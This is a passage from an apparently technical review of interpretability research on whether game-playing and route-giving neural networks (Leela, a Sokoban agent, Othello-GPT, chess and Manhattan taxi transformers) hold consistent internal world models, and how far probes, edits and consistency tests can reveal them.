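Leela's value output would be more useful to an overseer than its middle layers. Reading the middle layers wouldn't solve the problem, because Sandmann and colleagues picked out the forgotten puzzles using known solutions, and the earlier layers generally play much worse than the full network. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An overseer could try each legal move and compare the values without knowing the solution. This would probably be less accurate than 97.0%, because it involves comparing more than two moves, but Jenner and colleagues note that choosing moves this way produces stronger play than using the move probabilities.

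This method works because the exact rules of the game determine the position after each move. The network only has to evaluate positions, and researchers don't have to extract a transition model from its activations. The network's training targets also came from a search that used those rules to look ahead. Leela's internal look-ahead may therefore partly imitate that search, unlike the plans researchers have found in an agent that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from reward alone.

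## Plans inside a Sokoban agent trained without a world model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until every box is on a target. Researchers usually study a version with an 8 × 8 floor, some walls, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make a level unsolvable.

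In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether a model-free agent could learn to plan in such a game. They trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) by reward alone. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. The network learned to choose moves and estimate its future reward, but its training didn't require it to predict the next board.

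The DRC's activations have the same layout as the board. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory holds 32 grids, called channels, so every square has 32 numbers per layer. A layer updates the numbers at a square mainly from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using the same weights for every square. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

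The agent solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 84% for an earlier agent that used an explicit learned model of the game. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such behaviour rather than by mechanism. But a large enough collection of rules of thumb might behave in much the same way, so the only way to tell whether the network contains plans is to examine its activations.

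### A map of future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for two properties of every square on the board. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again before the level ends and, if so, in which direction it will next enter. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one. Each property has five labels: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers assigned the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

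A linear probe then predicted a square's label from the 32 numbers at that square in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", so plain accuracy would be misleading. The researchers used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of a label and is usually right when it predicts that label, and averaged it over the five labels. They also trained the same probes on the raw board:

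| Quantity and probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's next entry, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next entry, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next box push, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Next box push, 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

A larger patch improves the probe much more when it reads the raw board than when it reads the activations, so the network seems to store what will happen on each square at that square's own position. The raw-board baseline is easy to beat because a weighted sum of a few squares can't compute a route, so beating it shows only that the probe isn't solving the puzzle itself.

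The researchers also tried a more obvious format for a plan, a list of the next ten actions. Probes that read a whole layer predicted those actions only a little better than probes on the raw board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the result depends on choosing labels that match the network's own format, which here is a map of moves that doesn't record when each one will happen.

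### Plans that improve with time

If the map is a plan in progress, it should become more accurate as the network computes. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The map's predictions of what the agent would eventually do became more accurate over those ticks in all three layers. Some changes to the map look like revisions of a plan. In one level, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach no other. Two ticks later, it showed the other box going to a different target.

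Another set of levels has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and a second box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the second box onto its target earns a point immediately but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the decoded maps, the route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changes only when the route reaches the entrance, which suggests why longer corridors take more time.

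At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a small loop without touching a box, even though each step is penalized. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the decoded plan was worse than usual when these loops began and improved about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments. Making the agent wait six steps removed about three quarters of the early loops. The agent had apparently learned to delay pushes it couldn't undo until its plan was ready.

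### Steering the agent onto a worse route

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the map by editing it. They added the probe's direction for a label to the activations at a square, as Nanda and colleagues had done to edit the Othello board.

They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push the last box to a target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it took the shorter option. The researchers added "never" to the squares of the short route at every step, and added a direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level the long way:

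| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The edits changed both the decoded plan and the behaviour, which supports the claim that the agent acts on the map. But the effects of random directions varied greatly, so some arbitrary disturbances of the short route are apparently enough to make the agent take the long one. Editing only the start of the long route worked less well, especially for the agent's own path. Those edits seem to have worked largely by marking squares as closed.

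Edits could also improve the agent's play. The agent failed another 200 corridor levels when it had no extra time to think, but marking the right first steps on the map let it solve such levels without that time.

In a harsher test, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change single moves at about 24,000 points in play on difficult standard levels. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious dead end. Editing the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases by the first measure and 20.7% by the second. The hand-built levels had offered a second route nearly as good as the first, but most arbitrary changes to a move in a hard Sokoban level don't lead to a comparable route.

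### How the network draws a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the same group (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to the network's weights. They inspected the three layers' 96 output channels and found that many can be read without a probe. If a "box right" channel is active on a square, the agent is going to push a box on that square to the right. They call 59 of these path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent's own steps and 29 that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so the channels can represent two pushes planned for the same square at different times.

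The weights that connect these channels build the routes. Let R(x, y) be the activity of "box right" at column x and row y, counting rows downwards, and let D(x, y) be the same for "box down". If one considers only these two directions and leaves out the network's gates and duplicate channels, a tick does roughly this:

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) + a [R(x − 1, y) + R(x + 1, y)] + b [D(x, y − 1) + D(x + 1, y)] − c D(x, y) + e(x, y)

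The first term in a extends a route forwards. A box pushed right from the square on the left would arrive here and could then continue right. The second extends a route backwards. If a box is to be pushed right from the square on the right, a push from here could bring it there. The terms in b do the same for routes that turn a corner, and b is smaller than a, so routes go straight where they can. The term in c makes the two directions compete for the square. The last term, e, comes from the current image. It starts routes next to boxes and targets and is negative at walls and other places where a route has to stop.

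The same weights can erase a route. When a route runs into a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route square by square, and a different route can replace it. When the researchers forced the values at a wall in one large level to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it. They also searched 512 levels for cases where a planned step next to a negative square suddenly collapsed. Making the negative value positive prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other uses.

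### A box with two equal routes

Suppose a box stands in the top-left corner of a 3 × 3 area with a wall in the middle, and its target is in the bottom-right corner. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. Both routes take four pushes, and the agent has room to get behind the box on either route.

At first, the image activates both "down" and "right" on the box's square with similar strength. It also activates the two possible last pushes, "right" on the square left of the target and "down" on the square above it. Over the next ticks, the forward weights lengthen both routes from the box and the backward weights lengthen both from the target, until the two ends of each route meet.

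Meanwhile, the two directions suppress each other on the box's square. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.90, and each loses half of the other's value every tick. They become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.35 and 0.13, and on the third tick "right" falls below zero while "down" is still at 0.29. In the real network, support from the rest of the route keeps the stronger direction from fading too. The extension weights then spread the result along both routes, strengthening the winning route and clearing the other.

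Taufeeque and colleagues examined a level with two equally good routes. During the agent's second step, the network settled on "down" over "right" because its weights happen to reinforce "down" slightly more. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

The shorter route usually wins this competition because routes grow at about the same speed and it connects first, not because the network compares their lengths directly. The researchers removed this advantage by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long. Each had two squares left to go, and the network chose the longer one.

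### Channels that cause and channels that correlate

To check that the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had retained from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current image. Erasing this memory in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. The other channels therefore matter a little, and the researchers could not label 21 of them.

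They also changed the agent's moves by editing the channels directly, and compared the success rates with those of the 2024 probes under the same generous rule:

| What the researchers edited | Box movement | Agent movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directions found by probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |

The improvement is large for the agent's movements, but for boxes it is small enough to be partly noise. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had put weight on both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with them. Training rewards a probe for predicting the label, and a correlated channel helps with that even if the agent doesn't act on it. A reporter trained only on correct answers would have the same weakness. It could answer accurately in ordinary levels while reading activations that have little effect on the agent's choice, and in unusual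 levels its answers might not match the plan.

The account of the weights also explains why the agent can't finish some very large levels: its planned routes fade as they lengthen. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the layers' outputs by 1.2 let it solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on boards with an 8 × 8 floor. A correlation between probe readings and behaviour would not have suggested this fix.

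### Other networks and another game

The group trained four more networks from different random starting points, and they developed similar channels and extension weights. All of them use the DRC design, which gives every square of the board its own place in the network and passes information between neighbouring squares. This design suits Sokoban unusually well and makes the plan easy to find.

Bush and colleagues also tested other agents more briefly. A DRC with nine layers and one tick per move and another with one layer and nine ticks held maps that researchers could read and edit. So did a more ordinary image-processing network with 24 blocks and no memory, although the best layers for editing were not the best ones for reading. In a simplified Pac-Man, the original label for the agent's next entry to a square mostly failed. A version limited to the next 16 steps worked better, probably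 because that agent plans only as far as the next pill or ghost, not to the end of the game. The Pac-Man board is also a grid, and the researchers leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The 2025 account also doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior in Sokoban, including how it decides to leave one box halfway and work on another, and why moving an obstacle slightly can change its chosen plan for no apparent reason.

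### Plan, prediction and value in the same numbers

The extension weights contain part of a transition model. They encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values at walls encode where such a push is impossible. Training on reward alone produced these weights. Bush and colleagues go further and describe the agent as searching over an implicit model of its environment, because its map represents future actions and their relevant effects on the boxes.

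Whether the process counts as search is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each candidate plan's value and found none, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The weights suggest a middle position, in which alternative plans coexist for a few ticks but compete locally through the strength of their activations, and no separate component scores each plan as a whole.

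An active "box right" channel is part of the agent's plan, since editing it changes what the agent does. It is also a prediction, since the push usually happens. The channel's strength works as an estimate of value, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the agent chooses the direction with the stronger activation. The estimate is rough because the activations don't record how long a route is, even though training penalized the agent for every step.

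The labels that the probes read also combine facts about the warehouse with facts about the agent's plans. "A box will leave this square to the right" is true because the agent is going to push it. "Never" may mean that no push is possible, that a push would ruin the level, or that the agent has no reason to make one. A reporter that learned these labels would describe the agent's intentions very well, but it would often answer questions about the warehouse by describing what the agent plans to do.

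*Interpretable by Design* (2025) argues that the usual architecture causes this kind of problem because agents learn rich models and then "funnel knowledge through action selection". It proposes building separate modules for different kinds of query. The DRC has no such modules, and its forecasts and decisions share activations.

### Asking about a move the agent would never make

Bush and colleagues found one sign that the network can draw routes without the agent. When they showed it levels with the agent removed, it still drew routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the routes later vanished. This separates planning from acting, but the routes are still ones that would be useful to the agent.

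An overseer might instead write a push onto the map and read what the network adds. The steering experiments show that this can work. After an edit to the start of the long route, the network filled in the rest, which in effect answers the question "If the box goes this way first, how could it reach the target?"

Editing the agent's plan works much less well for bad moves. In the 2024 tests on hard levels, edits mostly failed when the push would have led to an obvious dead end, and the agent usually returned to a better plan once the researchers stopped editing a poor one. The researchers suggest that changing a single square may leave contradictory information on the others. An overseer can't learn from a failed edit what the bad push would have done. MuZero's learned transition model can run on any action, but it was also least accurate for the actions its policy would avoid.

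Even a successful edit would return a continuation, but after a push that makes the level unsolvable, no continuation exists. The path channels have no label for an unsolvable level. An empty map could mean that the level is unsolvable or that the network hasn't found the route yet.

A person could get around the problem by drawing the board as it would look after the push and giving it to the network as input. In lost positions the agent walks in circles until time runs out, and its estimate of future reward might also reveal that the position is lost. But the person would have supplied the transition, and the network would only evaluate the result, as Leela's value output does in chess. The estimate is also specific to the reward this agent can expect, so a low number could mean either that the level is lost or that the agent isn't good enough to solve it.

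## Do the networks behave as if they had one consistent world?

Probes and edits test a network on one position at a time, so a network that passes these tests may still be inconsistent from one input to the next. Researchers can test for consistency without looking inside the network. For example, if two routes lead to the same street corner, a network with a single map should allow the same onward journeys after either route.

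### Why legal moves prove little

Studies of networks trained on games usually report how often the predicted move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show that a high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with 7 columns and n rows, and continue until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is choosing a full column.

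Suppose a model ignores the game entirely and gives each column a probability of 1/7. With 1,000 rows, each column holds between 0 and 1,000 discs, so the share of positions in which no column is full is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move is legal in those positions, so a model with no information about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of them.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence, it has recovered the rules completely. But a model that is only nearly perfect may be wrong in exactly the cases where a move's legality depends on the board.

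### Same state, same continuations

Their own tests check more than one move ahead. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the current state and the next token determine the next state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that, in the smallest description of such a world, any two distinct states have at least one continuation that is valid from one and not from the other. That continuation may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest continuation that distinguishes them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

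Let q(s) be the state that a sequence s leads to, and V(q) the set of continuations that the rules allow from state q. Let A(s) be the set of continuations that the model accepts after s, meaning that it gives every token in them a probability above a threshold ε, normally 1%. A model of one consistent, correct world should satisfy two conditions, where X \ Y means everything in X that is not in Y:

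- Compression: if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then A(s₁) = A(s₂).
- Distinction: if q(s₁) ≠ q(s₂), then A(s₁) \ A(s₂) = V(q(s₁)) \ V(q(s₂)).

To score distinction, the researchers compare the shortest continuations that separate the two states under the rules with the shortest ones that separate them for the model. Recall is the share of the real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Compression is tested on pairs of sequences with no real differences, so a pair scores 1 if the model treats both sequences alike and 0 otherwise. To check this, the researchers sample 30 continuations after one sequence and check each token of those continuations after the other. The pair scores 0 if any token falls below the threshold.

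A model needs to pass both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board has a perfect compression score because it accepts the same continuations in every position, but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks that give directions. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. The networks are trained without access to the map, on sequences that each contain an origin, a destination, a list of moves such as "N" or "SW", and an end token.

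They built three training sets. The first had 2.9 million routes, the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides from 2014. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, which imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. They trained a transformer with 89 million weights on the first set and a separate one with 1.5 billion weights on each of the other two.

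The networks gave impressive directions. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for new pairs of origins and destinations, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the last layer. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
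| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The legal-move rates are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random walks could tell different places apart, but half the time it didn't accept the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers checked only the next move.

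The scores depend on the threshold, and a score of 0.50 shouldn't be taken to mean that a network has learned half the map. For the network trained on random walks, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79 in a smaller sample, while both distinction scores stayed above 0.95. Lowering it to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but cut distinction recall to 0.11, so none of the thresholds Vafa and colleagues tried gave near-perfect scores on all three measures.

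To draw the map implied by this network's directions, the researchers sampled 6,400 routes. Their algorithm followed the real streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible move, the algorithm added whichever street would let the route continue for longest. The resulting map has streets that run in a different direction from their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors in following a correct map don't seem to fully explain the network's mistakes.

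They also tested the networks with detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's move with a different legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from 99% to 69%. (The 1% refers to moves, although Quanta Magazine described it as blocked streets.) These routes average about 38 moves, so roughly a third would have included at least one detour. The fall is about what we would expect if a single detour nearly always made the route invalid. With 10% of moves replaced, only 8% of routes were valid. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its moves with random legal ones, and 51% of the time when the replacements were its least likely legal moves.

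### Random games and championship games

The two versions of Othello-GPT differ in much the same way. In Othello, the compression test asks whether two openings that lead to the same board also lead to the same accepted moves:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
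| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

The network trained on random games passes, so it has both a board that researchers can read and edit in its activations and consistent behavior. The other network's compression score of zero could have explanations besides an inconsistent board. Two openings may reach the same board but suggest different kinds of player, so someone predicting human moves could reasonably expect different games to follow. The test also treats a legal move that strong players avoid like an illegal one if both fall below the threshold. Neither possibility explains the failures after detours, because a network that knows the rules well should keep making legal moves after an odd one.

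The tests don't require access to activations, so Vafa and colleagues also ran a version of them on chatbots. They used puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seating plans that the clues allow. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. It often judged the same new clue possible after one set of clues and impossible after an equivalent set. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen 1.5, scored 0.53. All eight are now several generations old.

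### A good map behind inconsistent directions

A network can give inconsistent directions even if its internal map is consistent. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map in the activations of the taxi network trained on random walks. They averaged the network's activations at each intersection, then matched new activations to the nearest average. This identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

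They then changed the taxi's represented location by subtracting the direction for its current intersection from the network's activations and adding the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network made the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never made that move without the edit.

The network also represents where streets lead. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of the eight moves to predict which intersection the move would reach. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of their training, including moves the taxi didn't make. In another test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into a prompt whose other content had been averaged out, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. This was the correct next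 intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. In this test, a researcher supplies a state and an action and reads off the next state, which is closer to the vault's predictor than anything found in studies of Othello-GPT.

The policy includes what the researchers call a goal compass, a two-dimensional part of the activations that encodes the direction to the destination. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the network reached only 23% of the most distant destinations, down from 94%. The map, or at least the part of it that determines legal moves, therefore works without the goal compass.

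To explain why this network failed the consistency tests, Beckmann and colleagues trace its illegal moves mainly to crowding. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the directions for other intersections can promote moves that are legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. They made up 5.4% in the researchers' own version of the map test, but 57% of the rides that left the map did so from one of them.

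The researchers examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, 94 of which had failed the compression test, and decoded the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair. When they kept a set of routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although they could still decode the correct intersection after both routes in 99.8% of cases. The test was therefore partly measuring how difficult the rest of the journey was. This explanation may be incomplete. Adding the true position to the activations after every move raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

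The defence also doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one of these networks and 17% in the one with simulated traffic. Their probes for streets were right 24% and 12% of the time. Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the right intersection in these networks more than 90% of the time. The two teams trained and scored their probes differently, which may explain the gap. If the newer figures are right, the network that produces the most efficient routes has one of the least accurate maps.

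Changes in training may help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next activations, which rewards them for representing where each move leads. These networks trained for six passes through the random walks, because performance generally hadn't converged after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. When Beckmann and colleagues compared such a network with an ordinary one of the same size, its street probes were more accurate (95% against 82%), but its compression was only slightly higher (0.56 against 0.52).

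### An opponent that plays only legal moves

The compression test needs a threshold, and it samples continuations instead of searching for the worst ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids both limitations by searching for mistakes. It defines a network as sound if the network chooses a legal move after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample refutes soundness.

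The study trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million weights, using four training methods on each of six sets of games. One method was ordinary next-token prediction. Another taught the network to spread its probability over all the legal options at each point, which separates illegal moves from bad ones. The other two methods added a linear board probe to each of these and trained it together with the network. On new games from the same source as their training data, the networks' moves were legal between 94.65% and 99.98% of the time.

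The adversary plays White and makes only legal moves. The network plays Black and always chooses its most probable move. After a sequence s, the adversary scores each legal move a by the highest probability that the network M would give to an illegal reply b:

f(a) = max M(b | s, a), over all illegal b

It then plays the highest-scoring move. It wins if the network makes an illegal move or predicts that the game is over when it isn't. Each network played against it from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from that network's training games.

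None of the networks was sound. The adversary won at least 97% of its games against every network trained on random games. The next table covers the six networks trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Its last column uses a variant of the adversary that maximises the total probability of illegal replies:

| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Success of random legal moves | Success of the adversary |
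| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

Training on more games helped in every case. Unlike in the Othello and taxi results, networks trained on purposeful play looked sounder than those trained on random play. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this was an illusion, because a network trained on sensible games concentrates on a few good moves, and its replies may keep the game in positions like those it saw in training.

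They checked by starting the games with random legal moves instead of familiar openings. The original adversary had won about 38% of its games against the Lichess network. After 20 random moves it won 66.7%, after 40 it won 78.5%, and after 60 it won 86.4%. Even an opponent that kept playing random moves succeeded 49.5% of the time after 60 random moves. Karvonen's explanation for poor play after random moves, that the network predicts the moves of weak players, wouldn't explain these failures, because even weak players' moves in the training games are legal.

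Some of the adversary's successes are weak evidence about whether a network learned the rules of chess. Training games had at most 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became unreliable in longer games, especially the networks trained to predict all legal options. False endings are also common. Against the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, the adversary caused a false ending in 50% of games and an illegal move in 44%. About 70% of the Lichess games end early, mostly because someone resigns or the players agree to a draw, so a network trained on them can predict an early end without having misunderstood the rules. But the rise after random openings is still evidence that the rules were learned incompletely, because it occurs within the same network and continues as the openings get longer.

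### Does the decoded board determine the move?

Balogh and Jelasity's most surprising claim is that the boards that probes decode have little or no causal role in most of these networks. They trained linear probes on the last layer and give several kinds of evidence for the claim.

One of their adversaries chose the moves that made the probe's board least accurate. This did reduce the board's accuracy, but the adversary won only 54% of its games against the ordinary network trained on 10 million random games, less than an opponent playing random moves. Training the probe together with the network made the probe's board almost perfect on the larger sets of games, but the original adversary still won 97.6% of its games against the network trained on 10 million random games, compared with 97.2% without the joint training.

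They also compared gradients, which show how a small change in the activations would affect an error. Let x be the last layer's activations, L_B the probe's error and L_M the network's prediction error. If the prediction and the probe used the same features, the gradients ∂L_B/∂x and ∂L_M/∂x should tend to align. Their average cosine distance was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all 24 networks, where 1 means the gradients are at right angles.

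Finally, the researchers looked at illegal moves and asked whether they would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. If the network had simply lost track of the pieces, its mistakes should often make sense on the mistaken board. For the ordinary Lichess network, only 19% did. With a jointly trained probe, the figure was 2%. In other words, the decoded board usually ruled out the move that the network made. (The paper's text and the caption of its table define this figure in opposite ways, and only the caption's version fits the conclusion.)

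This seems to contradict the edits to Othello-GPT, where changing one square on the internal board changed the predicted moves almost exactly as the rules require. Karvonen's edits also worked in chess, though less precisely. Both sets of results could be right if they concern different layers, labels or training games.

The layers matter a great deal. Karvonen also edited his 8-layer chess network at one layer at a time. Without an edit, 41% of its moves were legal on the altered board. With an edit at a single layer, the figures were:

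| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal moves on the altered board | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

The edit at the fifth layer worked well, while the edit at the last layer had almost no effect. A researcher who tested only the last layer would have wrongly concluded that this network's moves don't depend on its board. Chawla and colleagues edited every layer in their Othello experiments, as Nanda and colleagues had done, and note that this may change the network more than necessary. In Karvonen's network, editing one middle layer was enough.

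The last layer should be different because the final step from activations to token scores is essentially a weighted sum. Working out which moves are legal means combining the contents of several squares, for example to check whether a bishop's path is clear, and a weighted sum can't do that. By the last layer, the network must already have turned the board into preferences for moves. The board may still be there because information persists in the residual stream, but the final step no longer needs it. We would then expect gradients at right angles even if earlier layers had used the board to find the moves.

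The choice of labels may also contribute. Balogh and Jelasity's probes label pieces as White's or Black's, while Karvonen's label them as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. A probe with unsuitable labels may rely on features that only correlate with the ones the network uses, as some probes did in the Sokoban agent. On the ordinary Lichess network, the probe was right on 97% of all squares, but on only 92% excluding empty squares it correctly identified. The labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the jointly trained probes used the same ones and were almost perfect.

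Differences in the training games explain less. They do seem to matter in Othello, where Karvonen reports that edits worked poorly on the network trained on human games, which also fails the consistency tests. But he successfully edited chess networks trained on 16 million Lichess games, essentially the same data as Balogh and Jelasity's largest set. Balogh and Jelasity also found that gradients were nearly at right angles for both random and human games. The networks differ in size and move notation, but nobody has shown whether that matters.

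The illegal moves are harder to explain away, because they show that a network can break the rules even when a probe decodes a board on which the move is illegal. But they don't show that the board is irrelevant to ordinary moves, because the adversary selects the positions where something else in the network is most likely to override it. Similarly, in 24% of the taxi network's illegal moves on the map test, its strongest signal was for the correct intersection, but weaker signals for other intersections promoted the illegal move. Removing that interference eliminated 90% of the probability of illegal moves in those cases. A probe that reported only the strongest signal would have been right about the taxi's position, and the network's moves would still have depended on its map.

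Balogh and Jelasity didn't try editing the board in the middle layers of the 24 chess networks, which would test the claim directly. Their results are strong evidence against using a last-layer probe to explain why a network chose its move. However, the jointly trained probes gave the correct board almost every time, even in networks that an adversary could force into illegal moves. They learned to do so from millions of correctly labelled boards, and people can't provide such labels for facts they have no way to check.

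## What the networks carry over when retrained on new questions

A reporter would have far fewer labels than the jointly trained chess probes and would have to answer questions about cases unlike the labelled ones. Its answers about those cases would depend on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules that fit its training data rather than others that also fit.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this bias called the inductive bias probe. It fine-tunes the network, which means training all its weights further on a new task, whereas the probes in earlier sections read activations. Suppose the new task is to label Othello games 0 or 1, the label depends only on the board, and there are 100 labelled examples. Many rules would fit those examples, but a network that has organised what it learned around boards should tend to learn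 rules that depend on the board.

### Respecting and distinguishing boards

In the simplest version, the researchers give each board a random label, fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and record its guesses on other sequences. They do this 100 times with new random labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, they score which sequences get the same guess as each other in copy after copy, rather than whether the guesses are correct.

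Let φ(x) be the board that sequence x leads to, and mₖ(x) the guess of the k-th copy. The two scores, for respecting and distinguishing states, are

R = P[mₖ(x) = mₖ(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D = 1 − P[mₖ(x) = mₖ(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

These two tests resemble the compression and distinction tests, and a network again needs to do well on both. However, they measure what a network learns next rather than which moves it already accepts.

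Chess gives a small example. The sequences 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same position, board A. The sequences 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 both lead to board B. There are four ways to label two boards, so suppose there are four copies, one for each. In this invented case, the network handles the second sequence as if it led to board B:

| Labels of A and B | e4 e5 Nf3 (A) | Nf3 e5 e4 (A) | d4 d5 Nf3 (B) | Nf3 d5 d4 (B) |
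| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

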